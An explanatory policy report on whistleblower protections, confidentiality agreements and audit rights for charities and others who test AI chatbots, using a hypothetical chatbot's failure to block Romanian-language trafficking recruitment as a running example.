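The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced it as S.1792 in May 2025 with support from both parties. People could report to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress or someone in authority at their employer. Those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay.

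The bill defines an employer as someone who pays a person for work. The House version, H.R.3460, has the same definition, according to Congress.wiki. If the developer paid the charity worker directly, she would probably count as a contractor. An unpaid survivor would not, and even if she did, double pay would give her nothing because she earned no wages.

The bill has support but has made little progress. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* announced that 22 groups had written to the chairman of the committee responsible for the bill to support it. Legisletter's *S. 1792* showed in June 2026 that the bill had not moved since the day Grassley introduced it, when it was referred to that committee.

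The same month, Grassley and Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. They also mention a separate draft, the Great American AI Act, which has its own whistleblower rules. Before relying on the amendment, a tester should check whether the final defence law includes it.

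#### Proposed amendments

Two non-profits, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), want Congress to strengthen the bill. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) sets out their proposed amendments. The most helpful one for a charity would protect anyone with access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement with the developer. It would cover the charity worker with the confidentiality agreement, and the survivor if she had access under a similar agreement. Testers of the public product would still have no protection.

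Another amendment would remove the words about failing to respond appropriately. As the bill stands, the red teamer would need reason to believe both that Fernway was dangerous and that the developer had responded badly. A developer that had blocked a single Romanian prompt could argue that it had responded. Gitau and colleagues also want to protect people who report violations of state AI laws. Without that change, the federal bill wouldn't protect someone who reported a breach of SB 53.

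They would also make retaliation more expensive and easier to prove. A company could face a fine of up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. If an employer punished someone within 90 days of a report, a court would presume the report was the reason unless the employer showed otherwise. Workers on visas could get temporary permission to stay in the country while their complaints proceeded.

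A red teamer's job is to report danger, so if she writes that Fernway helps traffickers and the developer sacks her, the developer might argue that she was doing her normal work, not blowing the whistle. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends that laws expressly protect such reports, which lawyers call duty speech. California's and New York's general whistleblower laws already do. The federal bill doesn't mention duty speech, and Gitau and colleagues don't include this protection among their amendments, although it would be easy to add.

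The two non-profits are less consistent about public disclosure. Gitau and colleagues, who include both Ganz and Koch, would protect someone who went public if official channels had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious. Ganz and Koch's guide, published the same month, advises against including such protection because the US has no precedent for it. The disagreement seems to be about what Congress would accept.

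There is also more precedent than they suggest. Federal law protects many government employees who speak to the press, and in 2015 the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter about cancelled security on flights. Extending this protection to employees of private companies would still be a large step. The EU directive already protects people who go public under conditions much like those Gitau and colleagues propose.

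### What a confidentiality clause can forbid

A developer can usually require testers to keep real secrets, such as the design of an unreleased model or the wording of an attack that still works, and can generally enforce that requirement against someone who gives them to a newspaper or a charity. But a contract can't make it lawful to hide a crime from the police or ignore a court order to testify, and US courts often refuse to enforce confidentiality against people who report crimes to the authorities.

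The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, an American law, protects all five people, including the volunteer. Under it, nobody can be liable under trade secret law for revealing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The act doesn't cover reports of a danger that breaks no law, and it doesn't expressly rule out a contract claim. The EU directive protects people from liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believed they had to reveal the information to expose a breach.

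A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism even when the facts are true and public. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong one and risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

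SB 53 forbids developers to use contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, but the ban doesn't extend to contractors or charities. The federal bill would prevent people from signing away their rights. Gitau and colleagues think this isn't enough, because an employee who reads a frightening clause may stay silent without learning that it is unenforceable. They would ban clauses that discourage reporting, as American securities regulators already do for reports made to them.

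A charity should refuse any agreement that includes:

- a non-disparagement clause
- a right for the developer to veto the charity's publications
- confidentiality for anything the charity finds in the public product
- a ban on revealing that the agreement exists
- a duty to warn the developer before contacting a regulator or the police
- personal liability for staff or volunteers, or a demand for survivors' names

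A civil society group can reasonably agree to keep an unreleased model's outputs secret until launch and to withhold working attacks for a fixed period. It should also ask for the agreement to confirm that anyone may report a suspected crime or danger to a public authority, take legal advice, or talk to a doctor or counsellor. Without the last of these, an agreement that covers "all outputs" could make a tester afraid to tell her therapist what she had read.

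### When an insider contacts the charity

Suppose an engineer at Fernway's developer reads the charity's report and emails a caseworker. He says his team found the Romanian problem in May and a manager postponed the fix, and he offers to send the test results.

An employee who reports concerns to a charity or journalist may be taking a bigger risk than they realise. SB 53 and the two states' general laws protect reports to authorities or people inside the company, but not to charities or journalists, and the federal bill would do the same. The developer could dismiss the employee and sue for breach of contract. If the employee copied files, the developer could add a trade secrets claim, and in a serious case the employee could face prosecution. They might also lose shares worth more than their salary.

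The charity has less to lose, but the developer could accuse it of acquiring trade secrets or encouraging an employee to break his contract. How it got the documents matters. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the US Supreme Court protected a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded phone call about a public dispute, partly because he had played no part in recording it. The ruling was narrow and has no force outside the US, but a charity is safer if it never asked for the material.

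The caseworker's first reply should therefore be short. She should ask the engineer not to send anything yet, not to use a work computer or account, and to speak to his own lawyer, since the charity's lawyer acts only for the charity. AIWI helps insiders find legal support, which is often free. Through its Third Opinion service, they can also anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. After getting legal advice, the engineer may decide to report to an authority first because he has more protection there. The caseworker should never ask him to copy a file, look something up or stay in his job to collect more information.

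The charity may not need his documents. If his lawyer agrees that he can tell the charity that the safeguards fail when a request in Romanian mentions seasonal work, the charity can test this on the public product and publish its own results. It should test other languages and kinds of work at the same time, because testing only that combination could help the developer identify him.

#### If documents arrive anyway

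Some insiders send everything in their first message. When this happens, the charity should call its lawyer before anyone reads the files, then keep one encrypted copy on an offline computer. It should give access to only two or three named people and store the engineer's name separately. Nobody should upload the files to a chatbot for a summary, especially not to Fernway.

The files might include users' conversations, and some of those users might be trafficking victims. The charity shouldn't read or keep more of the files than its lawyer says it must. If it finds CSAM, it should stop and follow the same reporting procedure as for an image that appears by accident. If the developer sends a legal demand, the charity must stop deleting anything that might be relevant, because destroying evidence could harm it more than the documents would.

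A genuine document can still mislead. The test results might come from an early version that the developer later fixed, or the manager might have postponed one fix because a better one was nearly ready. The charity should look for a second source and ask the developer about the facts without showing it the file. It shouldn't publish the original, since companies sometimes add hidden marks or small wording changes to each person's copy. A summary is safer, as long as it leaves out details that only a few employees would know.

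The charity also mustn't promise the engineer that nobody will learn his name. A court could order it to hand over its records, and the laws that let journalists protect their sources may not cover a charity. The charity can promise only to collect as little as possible about him and to resist such an order where the law allows. If he wants the public to see the documents, an experienced investigative reporter may protect him better than a caseworker.

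### The case against wider protection

Companies fairly object that wider protection would expose trade secrets. A developer that shares an unreleased model with 40 outside testers would have 40 more people who could reveal it and claim protection. But most of the proposed protection covers confidential reports to authorities, which competitors wouldn't see. SB 53 also exempts employees' reports from California's public records law. The risk is greater with public disclosure, where a mistaken tester could permanently expose a trade secret.

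The security objection is similar but more serious, because a public disclosure could include a working jailbreak. Gitau and colleagues would exclude classified information, but jailbreaks usually aren't classified. A better rule would protect disclosure of the warning but not of the method, a distinction the charity makes in its own reports. Ganz and Koch acknowledge that authorities also need secure systems and staff who understand the disclosures they receive.

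Some people will misuse the law. An employee who expects to lose his job for poor work could file a weak report and then claim retaliation, and the 90-day presumption would help him. He would still need a reasonable belief in what he reported, and the employer could defeat his claim by proving that it would have sacked him anyway. The EU directive also requires countries to punish people who knowingly make false reports. These safeguards are adequate for a large developer with a legal department, but even a weak claim would be expensive for a small employer, which under the federal bill could be the charity.

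It is also hard to decide whom to protect. In *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), the US Supreme Court extended the whistleblower protections in a law against financial fraud to people who work for a public company's contractors. Three justices dissented, warning that even a babysitter could now bring a federal case against a parent who worked for such a company. Gitau and colleagues use the ruling as a precedent for protecting outside evaluators. Their requirement of a written agreement partly answers the dissent, because it would protect people the developer had chosen to trust but not every user of its chatbot.

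Supporters of these protections argue that whistleblowers find problems that audits miss. Ganz and Koch cite research that whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. Fraud leaves financial records, so the figures may not carry over to AI. Such surveys also usually count tips from customers and suppliers, which is a reason to protect people outside the company as well as employees.

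Wider protection could still make it harder for the charity to get access. A developer that fears what testers might report can invite fewer of them, or offer access only to firms that depend on it for work. If Congress adopted the amendment, a developer that cut off a charity worker for going to a regulator could have to defend that decision in court, but it could avoid the risk by never giving her access.

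## Audit rights: from permission to a legal power

A developer that doesn't want outside testers can decline to invite them. Safe harbors and whistleblower laws don't change that, because they only protect people who already have something to test or report. An audit right is a legal power to require an audit, carry one out, or see its results, and the developer has to cooperate even if it objects to the people involved.

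A law can split this power among several people. It might order yearly audits but let companies choose the auditors, or show a regulator everything and the public nothing. Six questions help in judging any proposal:

1. Who can trigger an audit?
2. Who performs it?
3. Who pays?
4. What must the developer show?
5. Who sees the result?
6. What follows from a bad one?

### The SAFE KIDS bill

The *Safeguarding AI Features to Ensure Kids' Informed Digital Safety Act*, or SAFE KIDS Act, is a U.S. Senate bill by Republican John Curtis and Democrat Adam Schiff. It would require anyone who offers a general chatbot in the United States to assess the risks to people under 18, put safeguards in place and submit to an independent audit every year. Because the bill concerns only children, an auditor could examine whether a chatbot helps traffickers recruit 16-year-olds for sexual exploitation, but wouldn't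 have to examine whether it helps them recruit adults.

The audits happen every year without a request, but nobody outside government can request one. If the charity found a serious failure a month after an audit, it could not demand another. A company could also avoid the audit by convincing the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that it had completed a comparable one under another law or for an independent certificate.

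Auditors would have to meet FTC standards of conduct and independence, and have experience in AI, child development and child safety. They would use controlled test accounts and would not read real children's conversations. The FTC would also write standards for red teaming chatbots for risks to children. A charity could follow these in its own tests to make its results harder to dismiss. But the bill sets no deadline for the red teaming standards, and the audits can't properly start without them. The bill also gives auditors no exemption from CSAM law, so they couldn't test an image generator by asking it for illegal pictures. Authorised testers in Britain may eventually be able to do this.

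#### A conflict over the auditor's fee

The bill makes the provider pay for the audit. It also bars any auditor who has received funding, other compensation or a gift from a chatbot provider in the previous three years. The auditor must certify that it won't receive any during the audit.

These rules are hard to reconcile. An auditor breaks its promise if the provider pays it during the audit, and can't audit any chatbot for the next three years if the provider pays it afterwards. The simplest fix would be for the FTC to collect a fee from each provider and pay the auditors itself. The bill would then have to state that this money doesn't count as funding from a provider.

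The ban would also exclude many candidates. It covers money from every chatbot provider, including Google and Microsoft, not just the one under audit. It would disqualify a consulting firm that advises either company or a university laboratory with a grant from one. Read literally, it would also exclude a charity that had accepted $1,000 of research credits from OpenAI. Congress could keep the ban but exempt small grants that the auditor discloses.

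#### What happens to the findings

The provider would send the FTC a report within 90 days of the audit and publish a summary within another 90, so parents might wait six months to read about a dangerous failure. The full report would be confidential and exempt from freedom of information requests. The provider could omit trade secrets, personal information, security details and anything covered by a third party's confidentiality obligations from its summary. The last exception is too broad, because a provider could agree with a supplier to keep an embarrassing subject confidential. The FTC would also publish its own short summary of each report, which would give the public some protection if the provider's summary is misleading.

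The bill doesn't expressly require the provider to fix what the auditor finds. But if the audit reveals a breach of the law, the FTC could seek $1,000 per violation for each affected user. A company that failed to maintain one safeguard for 50,000 children could owe $50 million. The penalty rises to $10,000 for wilfully submitting false information or wilfully breaking the rules against child sexual exploitation. *Curtis, Schiff Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children from AI Chatbot Risks*, from the Office of Senator John Curtis, presents the audits as a way to ensure full compliance. Whether they would depends on how willing the FTC is to act on the reports.

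#### What outside groups would gain

Advocacy organisations could report incidents involving child safety to the provider and to the FTC. Both would have to set up a way to receive these reports, but neither would have to reply. It is also unclear whether the FTC's channel would accept a report of a test that the chatbot failed, because the channel covers incidents "regarding a child's use of an AI chatbot", and the tester would be an adult using an account created for an invented child.

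The bill would let "qualified researchers" ask for audit data. They must belong to an academic, non-profit research or independent research organisation, or show professional expertise in AI chatbots. They must also convince the FTC that their research is in the public interest and promise to meet its ethical and security requirements. A survivor's knowledge of grooming isn't expertise in chatbots, so the charity would probably need a research partner, as it would under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act.

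Even qualified researchers would see only anonymous audit data combined across companies, and they would have to promise not to identify the providers. They could learn, for example, that a fifth of chatbots had failed a test on grooming, but not which ones. A charity might find the testing methods more useful, and the FTC would have to share those on request.

The bill's whistleblower rule covers independent contractors as well as employees, so it would protect freelance red teamers, whom California's SB 53 leaves out. Employees and contractors could report child safety incidents to a manager, the FTC or Congress. The rule doesn't mention reinstatement or back pay, and it doesn't cover the charity's staff or volunteers.

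Outside groups would therefore gain places to send reports and a chance to see some data, but no right to test, so a provider could still close the charity's account after receiving its report.

#### Where the bill stands

Curtis and Schiff introduced the bill on 23 June 2026, according to the U.S. Senate's official record. In August, PolicySoup's *S. 4855 (119th)* still listed it as waiting in the Senate Commerce Committee. The committee's agenda for 5 August, in *Executive Session 24* (2026), included five other bills on children's online safety but not SAFE KIDS. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

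Its ideas might survive in another bill. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* lists the CHATBOT Act, which Curtis and Schiff also sponsor, among four bills that moved forward that day. The committee's *CHATBOT Act* (2026) summarises the April version, which provides for a scientific study of chatbots' effects on children and a compliance report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. Supporters of yearly audits could try to add them to that bill.

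### EU law in late 2026

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act already makes very large platforms and search engines pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The company chooses the auditor and must give the auditor relevant data, access to its premises and answers to questions. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties, including its duty to assess systemic risks, and gives a positive or negative opinion. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the company has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. It must publish the audit within three months of receiving it, though it can remove confidential material. Regulators see the full version. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the law.

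ChatGPT's first audit will probably not become public until early 2028, and it may not cover ordinary conversations. A charity can't order such an audit or choose the auditor, but it can send the auditor evidence. The law's preamble encourages but does not require companies to involve civil society and affected groups when they assess risks.

#### Complaints and evaluations under the AI Act

Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach complain to the national authority that supervises AI products. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article doesn't oblige it to investigate. As with whistleblowing, a harmful answer from an AI system might not be sufficient grounds on its own.

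Complaints about the underlying models follow a different route. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under the AI Act, only "downstream providers", meaning organisations that build AI systems on someone else's model, have a formal right to complain to the Office. Testing a model, however thoroughly, does not give a charity this right. A charity that offers its own advice chatbot could qualify, but it would also take on a provider's legal duties.

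The AI Act's strongest power is in Article 92, which lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can demand access through an API or by other technical means, including the source code. It can use this power when a company's documents aren't enough to tell whether the company has complied, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the act's panel of independent scientists. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. Since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

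The developer doesn't pay the experts, which is a great advantage over the other arrangements. But the Commission decides when to use the power and whom to appoint. A charity could send its findings to the AI Office or a member of the panel, but neither would have to act. The experts must have scientific or technical expertise in AI, so a survivor would probably take part only as an adviser.

#### The code of practice

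The general-purpose AI code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out how developers can show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter applies to the most advanced models. It commits developers to using qualified independent evaluators before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone suitable after a proper search. After release, developers must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access, including to versions with the fewest safeguards.

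In the same chapter, developers promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing or publishing, provided the evaluators follow rules on matters such as user data and public safety. The campaigners of 2024 would have welcomed this promise. Developers normally can't delay publication by more than 30 working days, which is close to the charity's 45-day deadline.

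But the promise protects only evaluators who receive access under the code, and the developer sets the criteria and judges the applications. The code focuses on four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. It mentions CSAM and NCII among other risks to consider but does not name trafficking. A child-protection charity should still apply, since a refusal would give it something specific to show the AI Office.

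### An audit profession for AI

Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 that specialist companies and non-profits should audit the leading AI developers. The auditors would check the developers' safety and security claims and compare their practices with their own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole organisation, including how it makes decisions and uses AI internally, because testing one model can miss dangers elsewhere.

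Readers of an audit need to know how much it can prove, so the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mostly about a particular system. At level 2, they need more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at its risks. At level 3, they would take still less for granted, and at level 4 they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for advanced AI in general and level 2 as the next goal for the leading developers. They acknowledge that nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

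The assurance an audit provides depends on the auditor's freedom to look beyond what the company offers. Suppose Fernway's developer says it tests for deceptive recruitment in 30 languages. An auditor who relied on the company might confirm that a document describes such tests. One with more access could read the results, interview staff and discover that the Romanian tests had been failing since May.

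Audits can go out of date within days if the developer changes the model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and to lapse when those conditions change. Auditors would combine occasional deep reviews with automated monitoring and extra checks after a major release or serious incident.

#### Who would audit the auditors

The proposed oversight body resembles the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US created after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. It would be a non-profit that could set standards for AI auditors, subject to final government approval, and revoke their accreditation. A separate accreditation programme would offer several tiers of certificate, plus endorsements for specialities. Brundage and colleagues also want standard contracts, so that companies can't shop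 around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people moving between developers and audit firms.

Affected groups have no formal role in this plan, which calls for expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. It would cover some of the harms that matter to them, since its risk categories include deliberate misuse and social effects such as encouraging self-harm. But auditors would mostly assess a company against its own claims and existing standards. If a developer has never promised anything about trafficking and no standard covers it, the auditor may have little to check.

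The plan could accommodate these groups without much change. Brundage and colleagues already suggest that auditors form consortia or hire subcontractors when they lack expertise. The accreditation programme could also include an endorsement for work on exploitation, which a firm could earn by showing that survivors help design its tests, approve the scoring rules and receive proper pay. Auditors would be free to choose their own measures, so they could use a charity's scenarios instead of the company's.

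| | SAFE KIDS bill | Digital Services Act audit | AI Act evaluation | Code of practice | Frontier-auditing proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who triggers it | Nobody, because it is annual | Nobody, because it is annual | The European Commission | The developer, before and after release | The developer, under pressure from customers, insurers or the law |
| Who performs it | An auditor who meets FTC standards | An auditor the company hires | The Commission or its experts | Evaluators the developer accepts | Accredited specialists |
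| Who pays | The provider, despite the funding ban | The company | The Commission | Usually the developer, which also gives free access | Usually the developer, until other arrangements exist |
| What the developer shows | Answers to test accounts and evidence about safeguards | Data, premises and answers to questions | The model, including source code if necessary | The model, including versions with few safeguards | Models, internal records and staff |
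| Who sees the result | The FTC, while the public gets summaries | Regulators, while the public gets an edited version | The Commission | The AI Office, plus anyone who reads what evaluators publish | Directors and some regulators, while the public gets a summary |
| What follows from a bad result | Possible FTC penalties | Recommendations to adopt or reject with reasons, and possible fines | Orders to reduce the risk or withdraw the model, and possible fines | The developer must take it into account in managing risk | It depends on customers, insurers and regulators |

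### How civil society could hold the right itself

None of these arrangements lets a charity trigger an audit. In other fields of law, outsiders hold a similar power without causing chaos.

#### Standing to demand an audit

American workers can ask the government in writing to inspect a suspected hazard at work. The government must inspect if there are reasonable grounds, or explain to them in writing why it won't. British consumer bodies designated by the government can make a "super-complaint" about a market that harms consumers, and the competition regulator has 90 days to respond. The Online Safety Act created a similar procedure for complaints to Ofcom, although a charity would have to check whether it covers a given chatbot.

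An AI law could combine these ideas. A charity would submit repeatable evidence of a serious harm and show that it had given the developer time to fix it. The regulator would then have 30 days to order an audit or publish its reasons for refusing, and the charity could challenge a refusal in court. A single alarming screenshot would not be enough evidence, but the charity's Fernway results would be, particularly if a retest had shown that the developer's fix was too narrow.

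This is probably the most valuable of the possible rights for a small organisation, which can run a good test but can't afford to investigate a company. It also demands less of developers than a right to sue, which legislators seem reluctant to create. The Senate Commerce Committee removed a right to sue from the Youth AI Privacy Act before advancing it, according to *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), an article by EPIC, a privacy group that supports the bill.

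#### A seat in setting the scope

An annual audit is of little use to the charity if nobody tests for trafficking. The Kids Online Safety Act, a bill that U.S. senators introduced in May 2025, has a useful model. Its auditors would have to consult parents, young people with relevant experience, and civil society. They would also have to consider whether safeguards work less well in languages other than English, the problem the charity found in Fernway.

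That bill's audits would cover large services for user-generated content, so they would miss most chatbots. The House of Representatives passed a related measure, the KIDS Act, in June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), the measure also requires annual audits but applies only to platforms where users can search for and follow each other. The KIDS Act requires platforms to answer reports of harm to minors within ten days, which would be a useful addition to SAFE KIDS.

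Consultation alone is weak, because the auditor can ignore the advice. A stronger law would let a panel of survivors, caseworkers and child-protection specialists add a fixed number of subjects to each audit. The auditor would have to test any other subject the panel proposed or explain in the published report why it did not. The panel should also see the scoring rules before testing starts, for the same reason that the charity fixes its own rules in advance.

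#### Power to appoint the auditor

German employment law goes further. A works council, which employees elect to represent them, can bring in an expert at the employer's expense. Since 2021 the law has presumed that the council needs one when it has to assess the employer's use of AI, but the council and the employer must still agree on details such as the fee.

Survivors of trafficking have no elected council, so a law would have to specify who speaks for them. The independent panel in the four-tier scheme could represent them. It might choose the auditor from a list of accredited firms, or appoint one member of each audit team. Appointing one member is more practical at first, because the rest of the team could supply the technical skills while the panel's member made sure the team didn't drop awkward subjects.

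#### Amending SAFE KIDS

Congress could add much of this to SAFE KIDS with a few amendments. The FTC would have to consider evidence-based requests for extra audits, and it would gain a fund to pay auditors and a panel to help set the scope. Qualified researchers could see results for named companies, and providers could not close an account because its owner had reported an incident in good faith. The charity would still have to test the public product at its own expense, but a developer could no longer end the matter by ignoring the charity's emails.

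### Objections

#### Trade secrets and security

A developer may reasonably object to showing its source code or training methods to people who campaign against it. Most of the rights above don't require this. A charity can request an audit and help choose its subjects without seeing confidential material. The auditor sees that material, and Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers. They suggest letting only part of the audit team read the most sensitive records, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

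The law should also list what a developer can't keep secret from the public: how often a safeguard failed, in which languages, when the company found out and whether it has fixed the problem. None of this would help a competitor copy the model. The auditor should write the public summary, with the developer's objections attached, because a company that summarises its own bad audit has a conflict of interest.

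Security is a better reason for withholding details, and the charity's practice of publishing the warning but not the prompts would work here too. A regulator would also need to protect the unedited reports, because a collection of every leading developer's weaknesses would attract hackers.

#### Cost

Annual audits could be a heavy burden on small providers. SAFE KIDS sets no minimum size for providers, and its exemption for chatbots with a narrow purpose may not cover a charity's advice chatbot that can discuss housing, debt and immigration. The charity might then have to pay for an audit every year.

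The Kids Online Safety Act, as introduced, limits audits to platforms with more than ten million monthly users in the US. A similar limit would exempt the charity, but also small companies that sell sexualised companion chatbots and may have hardly any safety staff. A better rule would require yearly audits of large providers and audits of small ones only when someone presents credible evidence of harm. A fund that charged developers according to their revenue could pay for both kinds of audit.

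#### Auditors who need the client

An auditor whose client can replace it has a reason to be lenient. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work for the company. Companies still choose and pay their auditors under the Digital Services Act, though it limits this sort of conflict by barring auditors who sold the company related services in the previous year and by preventing anyone from auditing the same company for more than ten years in a row.

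There is good evidence that changing this works. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show which mattered most. An AI regulator could copy all these changes, since rerunning a sample of an auditor's chatbot tests costs less than remeasuring a chimney's emissions.

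Charities can have conflicts of interest too. One might demand an audit to attract publicity, or accept money from a developer that wants to cause trouble for a rival. An organisation that uses an audit right should therefore disclose its funding and should not be able to appoint itself or a close partner as the auditor. If it knowingly submits false evidence, the regulator could suspend its right to request further audits. It should not lose that right merely because an audit finds nothing, or small groups would hesitate to request one.
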